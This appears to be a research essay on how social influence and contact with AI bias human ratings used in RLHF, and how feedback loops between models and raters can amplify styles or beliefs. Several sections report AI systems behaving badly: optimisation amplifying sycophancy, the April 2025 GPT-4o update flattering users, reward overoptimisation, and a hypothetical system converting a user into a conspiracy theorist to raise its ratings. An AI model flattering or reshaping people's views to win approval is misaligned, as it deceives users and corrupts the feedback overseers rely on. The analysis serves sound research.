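Manski points out that two models of student achievement can fit today's results equally well but predict different effects from a new teaching method. In the first, students respond to their classmates' achievement. In the second, they respond only to the skills their classmates had on entering school. If the new method changes how much students achieve with the skills they bring, only the first model includes the further effect of the change in classmates' achievement. A model that leaves out social influence can miss the same kind of effect. With J at 1, the learned gap is 0.39. Suppose raters discover that the date in the longer answer is doubtful, and the private gap falls by 0.4, from 0.2 to −0.2. A developer who treats the whole 0.39 as private taste would subtract 0.4 and predict an almost even split, but once expectations have adjusted, only 40% of raters choose the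 longer answer.

RLHF uses the reward model's predictions to train a policy to produce high-scoring answers for users, who often read a single answer with no sign of what anyone else chose. If 55% of users would privately prefer the longer of two answers, a reward model that learned that 95% of raters choose it overstates the preference, and one that learned that 10% do favours the wrong answer. Both models could still be equally good at predicting new ratings from the raters who trained them.

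This remains a problem even if the developer wants the majority's view. Fitting a reward model to many raters' choices already gives the majority more influence over the scores. When each rater also leans toward what they expect the majority to prefer, the method counts the majority twice, which is why the gap nearly doubles when J is 1.

A strong social term can also keep an old majority in place after tastes have changed. The raters with J at 3 start with 95% choosing the longer answer. If the private gap falls from 0.2 to −0.2 as before, 55% of them privately prefer the shorter answer. But each still expects nearly everyone else to choose the longer one, so the share choosing it falls only to 90%. A reward model that continued to favour the longer answer would predict 90% of the ratings correctly.

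## Does contact with AI change the judgements of raters and users?

AI output can change people's judgements even when nobody tells them what other people prefer. If months of contact with AI change the private gap h, a developer could remove the whole social term and still train on judgements that AI has changed.

Randomised experiments show that AI output can change how people classify what they see and which opinions they express, at least over a single session. There is much less evidence that exposure changes which style of answer people like. Month-long trials show that how much people like a chatbot's manner changes with use, but not always in favour of the manner they were exposed to.

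### Perception: a slight bias that grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to a model and back to people. The experiments had 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

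The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. They showed it new groups of faces, half of which were again more sad, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The same network trained on correct labels was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias.

Noise in the labels explains the increase. When the researchers took correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network reproduced the 3% bias without increasing it. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the network gave that answer every time. Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the network could do no better than always give the more common answer, which matched 53% of the labels. The participants' answers were between these two cases, since they were right 63% of the time.

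Ratings of AI answers are also noisy, but a reward model can represent a 53–47 split as a score gap of 0.12 rather than choosing one side, as this network did. Training the policy can still turn that small gap into a stronger preference.

Fifty new people judged 150 groups of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For another 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed.

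More importantly, the share of participants' first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3% overall. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they must have learned the bias from earlier trials.

Participants' independent labels changed, perhaps because the faces came to look sadder to them, or perhaps because they learned to answer "more sad" when unsure. Answering that way would have been sensible if they believed the network was better at the task, since they could earn a bonus for performance.

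Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. Participants who studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about the same as the first group. When another group saw these participants' answers, its initial answers hardly changed. Two further groups saw answers from one source, either people or the network, but were told that they came from the other.

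| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants deferred to answers labelled AI, whether a person or the network had produced them. The bias they learned depended more on the answers themselves than on the label, and the network's answers were more biased than people's. Not telling raters that a suggestion comes from AI would therefore reduce their deference but might not stop them from learning its bias. The human answers contained only a slight bias to learn, so the comparison doesn't show that people resist human influence in general.

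Contact with an accurate system improved people's judgement in a second experiment. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and gave their answer before seeing an algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with an algorithm that was always correct. When the algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. This overestimate reached 5.0 points in a follow-up where a new group saw only the biased algorithm, for longer.

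In one study, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the measured influence was equal. Asking raters whether AI has affected their judgement is therefore a poor way to find out. A developer can test whether contact with AI has made raters better or worse at questions with a known answer, but has no such test for questions of tone.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. It produced White men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

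The direction of such effects depends on what the AI produces. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits that fitted strangers' faces. Advice that followed gender stereotypes increased participants' stereotyping, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it, though less effectively. The advice stayed on the screen, so participants may have used it without changing their own impressions. Glickman and Sharot's design avoids that problem, but they did not test how long the learned bias lasts.

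### Opinion: writing and reading with a slanted assistant

AI can also shift people's opinions while they believe they are expressing their own. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position, and most had not noticed its bias.

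Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent its suggestions from shifting their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people who write down a view, even with help, partly persuade themselves of it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another mechanism. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. A person could approve every sentence and still end up with a one-sided essay. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. If it is right, comparing AI answers has a similar limitation, because a rater choosing between two answers cannot reward an idea that neither contains.

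Reading AI text can be enough to shift people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its stance. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but it did not shift intentions or policy views more.

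These are large randomised experiments with different tasks, so the short-term effect on stated opinions is well supported. This effect matters most for raters who judge whether an answer is fair or politically neutral. If their own assistant has moved them toward one side, they may mark an answer as balanced when it leans the same way. But none of these experiments measured ratings of AI answers, and a survey taken after one task cannot show whether the new opinion lasts until the next day's rating work.

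### Taste: what a month of use changes

The best evidence on taste comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activations of one language model to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion and showed interest in a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks.

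After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold versions had risen by similar amounts. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

Familiarity therefore made people like the warm style less and the other more, so people don't simply come to prefer whatever an AI gives them. Ratings from a first meeting also overstate how much regular users will enjoy a warm manner, and Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preferences in single interactions.

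After the month, however, people who had used a warm version were more interested in future AI companionship than those who had used a cold one, by about 6 points out of 100. A separate trial, in which 1,506 people had one conversation, found no such difference a month later. A developer who measured only demand after a month of use would conclude that users wanted more warmth, even though their enjoyment of it was fading.

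*Tailored to you* (2026) also followed people over several sessions and found that they rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over time, whichever version they used. Their standards may have changed, or they may have learned to ask better questions.

Contact also affects whether people choose AI. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants were randomly assigned to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference held for people who had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations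 were personal.

These results concern a preference for a source of support, not for the way AI writes. Kirk and colleagues come closer to measuring the latter, but each of their participants used only one version of the chatbot. Ratings could have fallen because that chatbot lost its novelty, rather than because participants came to value warmth less in other answers.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), people chose between literary passages without knowing who had written them. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to those from ordinary chatbots, while other college-educated readers judged the chatbots' passages better written. The experts were more put off by typical AI features such as clichés. But the two groups differed in literary training, and the study did not vary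 how much AI prose they had read, so the comparison does not settle whether contact with AI changes readers' judgements.

The claim that annotators come to prefer the style they rate remains plausible but unproven without a direct test. Researchers could randomly assign some raters to read one model's prose for several weeks, then ask them and an unexposed group to compare new answers from unnamed sources.

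### When the rater can see an AI's suggestion

The effect on labels is much larger when raters see an AI suggestion as they label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

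Without suggestions, annotators' majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's labels. For other annotators, who could see GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators accepted rose from 8% to as much as 38%. The number of quotations assigned to the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, which would change a researcher's account of why people got vaccinated.

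The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when judged against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 when judged against annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same. A second model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

Annotators' labels moved toward the model's when they saw its suggestions. They did not work faster, but most groups felt more confident. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as before, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation for the shift. Some may have recognised themes they would otherwise have missed. The experiment had no expert answer key, so it cannot show whether the labels got worse.

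In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers, asking 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% did not help. Most participants had no earlier measure of their attitudes, and they performed much like those who favoured AI, so uncritical acceptance may be common among ordinary annotators.

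Attitudes were also linked to subjective ratings. In the emotional support experiments, people who had asked for an AI and got one rated its empathy higher than people who got one against their wishes. An LLM judge found no difference between the two groups in how empathetic the AI's messages were.

Arguments can move ratings even when they add no evidence. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer, and raters saw one or both. Average ratings were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with the favourable argument than with the unfavourable one.

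An argument against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point compared with earlier ratings made without any argument. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by nearly half a point. But an argument for a correct answer also lowered its rating, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers suspect it is less certain than they had thought.

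Chatbot answers often include arguments for their own conclusions. These results suggest that such arguments could lead raters to give a wrong answer higher ratings, even when judging it requires no special knowledge. But the raters could see the argument throughout, so the experiment measured its immediate effect, not whether it changed their minds lastingly.

Most pairwise rating for RLHF doesn't show the rater a suggested choice, so the figures from assisted labelling don't apply to it. They do apply when developers ask people to approve an LLM judge's verdicts, and high agreement between the person and the judge is then weak evidence that the judge is right.

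### When the rater hands the work to an AI

Some raters get AI help without the developer's knowledge. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen signs of LLM use. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

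The 44% figure is a share of researchers. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% used LLMs to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used LLMs to answer open-ended questions. The second figure would exclude anyone unwilling to admit using them, and both may be out of date.

Both figures come from writing tasks. Raters of AI answers mostly choose between responses, and no comparable estimate exists for them. They may be less tempted to use a chatbot when the task takes one click, but comparing two long technical answers properly can take many minutes, and a chatbot can pick one in seconds. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is hard to detect because software that detects AI text relies on statistical differences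 in writing style, which are absent from a choice between A and B.

Asking raters to explain their choices would provide some text to examine, but they could have an LLM write that too. The researchers in the survey mostly looked for an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Judgements of style are subjective, and checking for speed also flags careless raters who didn't use an LLM.

Hidden LLM use by a minority of raters could reverse a close result. Suppose 45% of raters privately prefer the longer of two answers, but a third of all raters, whatever their own preference, let an LLM choose, and it always picks the longer one. The developer would then record 63% of raters as preferring the longer answer (two-thirds of 45%, plus 33%), even though most raters do not.

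When raters consult an LLM, the harm depends on what the developer wanted to learn. An LLM may be more accurate than a tired annotator at judging whether a piece of code works. But a developer who wants to know which reply people would rather receive has paid for human judgement and got an LLM's instead. Raters who consult the same model will also share its errors, and collecting more ratings from them won't average those errors out.

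## What happens when a model is trained on feedback it has helped to shape?

When contact with a model changes what raters like, the next model learns from tastes that the last one helped to form. Developers collect ratings in rounds, so a small change in taste could grow, level off or fade over successive models.

### One round of the loop, and the next

Suppose 55% of raters privately prefer the longer of two answers. The reward model learns a score gap of 0.2, and optimising against it produces a policy that writes long answers much more often than a 55–45 split would justify. After release, people read those answers every day. If they come to like length, perhaps 57% of them will choose the longer answer when they rate the next version, and the next reward model will learn a wider gap.

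In their experiment with sad and happy faces, Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the changed answers, so claims about what happens over many rounds rest mostly on theory and simulation.

A small calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a fraction λ of people's taste comes from exposure to the current model, while the rest stays as it was originally. Suppose also that the policy exaggerates the taste it has learned by a factor g. Then:

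next gap = (1 − λ) × original gap + λ × g × current gap

With λ at 0.3 and g at 2, an original gap of 0.2 becomes 0.26 after one round and 0.30 after two. It levels off at 0.35, where 59% of raters choose the longer answer. In general, the gap settles at (1 − λ)/(1 − λg) times its original value. These values are only illustrative, because λ and g are unknown for real raters and models.

| Share of taste from exposure (λ) | Exaggeration (g) | Where the gap settles |
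|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | at its original value |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.75 times the original |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 times the original |
| 0.45 | 2 | 5.5 times the original |
| 0.5 | 2 | no stable value |

Exposure alone does not widen the gap, because when g is 1 the model shows people their own taste and they have no reason to move. When g is 2, the result becomes very sensitive to λ as λg approaches 1, and when λg reaches 1 the gap never settles. In the last row of the table, the gap grows by 0.1 every round. In practice the growth would have to stop, since a policy can't write long answers more than 100% of the time, but by then the model would have taken the style to an extreme.

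A light penalty for moving away from the starting model makes g large. If the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the starting model favored neither longer nor shorter answers, the best policy's log-odds of writing the longer answer are ten times the learned gap. If exposure pulled raters' taste toward those log-odds, a λ of just 0.1 would be enough for the gap to keep growing. Real training only approximates the best policy, so the actual multiple is probably less than ten.

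### Why a stable reward model can still be a bad one

Training a model on feedback it has helped to shape is a simple case of what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2021). In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces related ideas back to work on economic forecasting in 1928.

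A model is performatively stable if, once its release has shaped the data, no other model has a lower error on those data. Retraining on them therefore returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is evaluated on the data that its own release produces.

A version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 70% raises the chance to 74%, and a prediction of 74% raises it to 74.8%. Repeatedly updating the prediction to match the new chance moves it toward 75%, where the two are equal and the prediction is stable.

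The optimal prediction, measured by average squared error, is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This prediction has a lower error than the stable one because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Neither concept measures whether a model trained on ratings serves people's original judgement. In the recursion, the gap of 0.35 is stable because the reward model predicts current ratings as well as possible and retraining changes nothing. Yet that gap is 1.75 times what raters wanted before the loop began. Performative optimality could be worse, because a reward model would score better by making raters more predictable.

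The same applies to the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) studies policies that change both their environment and the rewards they receive. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining can settle on a stable policy that earns less than the optimal one. Chen and Huang's method reaches the optimal policy by estimating how small changes to the policy affect its reward after the environment has reacted. The method needs a regulariser strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. This term plays a similar role to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But if the rewards come from people the policy has influenced, the optimal policy may be one that makes people easier to please.

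Retraining may not reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to one, closing a constant fraction of the remaining distance each round, if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. They also show that it can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. The limit on the data's sensitivity plays the same role as the requirement that λg stay below 1. The error measure for a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not directly guarantee that RLHF will converge.

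*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later result by Farina and Perdomo that holds no matter how strongly the model affects the data. It applies to a mixture of models instead of a single one, and the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds, far more than the 14 that Lambert mentions for Llama 2.

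### What repeated RLHF does when raters stay the same

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of rating, reward modelling and optimisation to test whether repeating the process fixes overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors and gets higher scores for worse answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the simulated ratings had 70 or 160 million.

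Each round of training brought the learned reward model closer to the simulated rater, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Training on the ratings from all rounds together worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable, because a policy that continued from the previous round often could not recover from early overoptimisation.

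This is good evidence that fresh ratings help a reward model match raters whose preferences are fixed. The simulated rater's taste never changed, so λ was zero. If real raters' tastes move toward the model, the same procedure would fit the reward model to their changed tastes, and the narrowing gap between reward model and rater would look like success. Wolf and colleagues found that even with this fixed rater, the learned scores diverged from the rater's again in every round once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

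*The Alignment Game* (2025) is a theoretical study of repeated Bradley–Terry training in which a model's owner and the public both shape what the model learns. It finds long-run trade-offs between diversity, fairness and stability, and proves an impossibility result related to those in voting theory. One successful round of training therefore does not show that many rounds will turn out well.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

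The factor g can differ between traits. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation exaggerates sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed.

The best policy weights each of the starting model's answers by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If optimisation is weak, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough.

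Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4, and the trained policy agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the trained policy would agree 7% of the time. A model that already answers confidently and correctly therefore has some protection against a biased reward.

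Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose 99% of agreeing answers score 0, the other 1% score 1, and every correcting answer scores 0.1. Correcting answers have the higher average, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect optimisation to reduce agreement. With β at 1 it does, lowering the rate of agreement from 20% to 19%. With β at 0.1, optimisation is stronger, and the few high-scoring agreeing answers get so much weight that the rate rises to 95% instead.

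The bias toward agreeing with users begins with raters' choices between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive. A few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in most others. Because the bias is toward whatever the user believes, equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing questions would not remove it.

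Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

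The match between scores and behaviour supports their explanation. It also means that optimising against the same reward model can make answers more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on others. The 30–40% figure depends on the choice of questions and on answers written under instructions to agree or correct, so it does not estimate how often users encounter the problem.

They also suggest, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a false belief is likely to favour an answer that shares it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings from the person who asked.

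One proposed way to prevent training from increasing a model's agreement with false beliefs is to subtract a penalty from the score of answers that agree with them. The right penalty provably keeps agreement at the starting model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. This method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and optimisation could exploit the detector's mistakes. The raters' bias also remains, so the developer has to apply the penalty again after each round.

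### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how user feedback can make a released model agree with users more. OpenAI rolled out the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

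The usual checks did not catch the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it had enough evidence to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

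This is strong evidence that feedback can look favourable while a model gets worse, though only OpenAI could examine the causes directly. It does not show a complete loop, in which the model also changes what users like, because the update was available for a few days and the company did not report such a change. The quick withdrawal also depended on users seeing how the update differed from the earlier version. If a model became more agreeable over ten releases, users might complain less because their expectations would have changed along with it.

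### Can a population lock in a false belief?

Qiu, He and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that feedback between people and AI can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity with some random error. An AI learns their beliefs, combines them and reports the result back. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

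Whether beliefs converge on the truth depends on the product of the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the AI's. They converge if the product is 1 or less, and almost surely do not if it is more than 1. With 100 people, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the product from 0.81 to 1.21.

Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so early measurement errors count for more and more and later evidence can't correct them. The result depends heavily on early luck, as in an information cascade.

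The threshold looks easy to cross in a large population only if the AI adds up people's confidence without giving each person less weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust per person may fall as the group grows. If the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of 0.01, the product would equal the weight people give the AI, and it would pass 1 only if they trusted the AI's belief more than their own. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not that real systems are near the threshold.

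The team also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. For each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, a second copy of the model acted as an authority and summarised the group's views, and each simulated person then updated their own. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the world. Because the same language model played every part, its biases may also have pulled the opinions together.

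Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

Diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downward at all three version changes with available data, though one of these results did not hold up well under other measures of diversity. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed toward a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

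These results are weak evidence for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues do not know why diversity dropped after the version changes, and another event around the same time could explain it. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect measure of what they believe. Someone who starts using ChatGPT mainly for work may mention fewer moral questions without changing their mind about any of them. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, and the team suggests AI companies are well placed to run one.

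### When the person has changed

Clear evidence that a system changed someone's preferences would not establish whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at minus 100 by his original standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at plus 100. If a system adds up his ratings as they arrive and has at least three opportunities to show him a conspiracy theory, it gets the highest total by converting him.

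They liken standard RLHF to an objective that counts only the person's final judgement, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Under that objective, converting Bob is worthwhile even with one opportunity. The example shows what such an objective rewards, but not that training on short, separate answers has led a model to discover this kind of strategy.

Relying on Bob's judgement from before training would help only if the developer had asked him early enough. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when asked, the policy that scores best by that judgement keeps him one, and draws him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining may not undo it, because the changed Bob will ask for the same behaviour again.

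They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. One objective allows the AI to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no AI. In Bob's case, this rules out every action.

Holding on to people's earlier preferences also has a drawback when their circumstances change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates 1,000 people whose values are influenced by experience, other people and a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user's current values toward that average. This doesn't exaggerate the user's values, but it slows their adjustment to new circumstances.

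For one person and one assistant in steadily changing circumstances, the analysis gives:

lag = speed of change × (AI influence + AI updating rate) / (AI updating rate × rate of learning from experience)

With the simulation's default values of 0.1 for influence, 0.1 for updating and 0.05 for learning, the person falls 40 time steps behind. Without the assistant, the lag would be 20 steps. Doubling the assistant's updating rate reduces the lag to 30 steps.

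People in the simulation decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches their values. If the assistant and their values are out of date in the same way, use stays high. The team calls this a trust trap. A satisfaction survey would not reveal it, because people would be satisfied with an assistant that shares their outdated values. Similarly, a reward model can be accurate about raters whose tastes have shifted.

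The simulation assumes that keeping up with changes in society's norms is good. If norms changed for the worse, the same lag would protect people. The simulation also keeps the population fixed, with no new young people whose values formed under new conditions, so it may overstate how long old norms would last.

### What could weaken the loop

Including raters who have had little contact with the model reduces its influence on the next one. Suppose half the ratings come from people whose taste the model has not changed. With λ at 0.3 and g at 2, the learned gap settles at about 1.2 times its original value instead of 1.75, and λg would have to reach 2 before the gap grew without limit. Such people may be hard to find for a popular product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update.

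In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a developer retrains a model on outputs that users have selected, while the users' preferences drift toward the model. The long-run behaviour differs qualitatively when training also includes a fixed set of reference data. Keeping the ratings from every round, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, might therefore also weaken the loop. However, old ratings also make the model slower to adapt when people have changed their minds for good reasons.

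Competition between models helps if people use several that lean in different directions, because the effects of exposure to each partly cancel out. It helps less if developers train on similar data and reward the same style. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes another problem. If people choose a model that suits their politics, each model gets feedback mainly from one side. The average across all models could then stay in the middle while individual models moved further apart.

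Competition for approval can also worsen the behaviour each developer rewards. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that misalignment emerged when language models competed for simulated audiences. The paper notes that real users might limit this effect because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented information.

Outside experience should correct raters best where mistakes have visible consequences. A programmer whose code fails has a reason to distrust the answer, even if they liked its style. Someone judging whether a reply is too warm gets no comparable correction. In the simulation of changing norms, doubling the rate at which people learn from experience halves the lag.

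An accurate AI can improve people's judgement, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's task with moving dots. A model that learns from working programs or checked proofs also uses evidence that did not come from its raters, and Qiu and colleagues list such evidence among the forces that work against lock-in. For these tasks, a rater whose judgement has moved toward the model's may simply have learned something.

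Familiarity can also weaken the loop. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people enjoyed the warm versions less as they used them more. In the recursion, a reaction against the model's style makes λ negative. With λ at −0.3 and g still at 2, the gap settles at about 0.8 times its original value, after swinging above and below that level. But demand for AI companionship was higher among users of the warm versions, so a developer who trained on that demand could keep making the model warmer.

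## Which ways of collecting ratings make them more independent?

A developer can easily stop raters from copying each other by hiding what others chose. It is harder to stop them from guessing what others prefer, and harder still to find and hire raters whose taste AI has not already shaped.

### Hiding scores and other people's choices

Hiding earlier votes prevents information cascades and removes the pressure of a visible majority. Arena and most paid annotation projects already hide them.

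The experiments with song downloads and planted upvotes give good evidence that visible scores change choices. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey, 2018) shows that the effect can also last. It compared beers that had received a high first rating on one website and a low one on another, so the beer's quality could not explain a later difference between the sites. The first rating still had a noticeable effect after 20 or more further ratings, which is more than most StackExchange answers get.

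Hiding scores on a public forum makes it harder for readers to find good answers. A site could hide scores only from people who have not yet voted, or only for the first few hours, when a single vote has the most influence. Hiding votes also removes useful evidence about facts, though links to reliable sources can partly replace it.

LLM judges need the same protection, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise the independence of their evaluations too.

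### Recording a first judgement

When raters need to discuss a hard case or see an AI's suggestion, the developer can first record each rater's judgement, then store any revised answer separately. This keeps the discussion or suggestion from influencing the first label, and the difference between the two labels shows how much the rater's judgement changed.

Withholding suggestions at first does not have to slow the work. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators spent 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because the assisted groups also had to say how helpful the suggestions were. Asking for a second answer takes extra time, but developers can ask for one only when it is useful.

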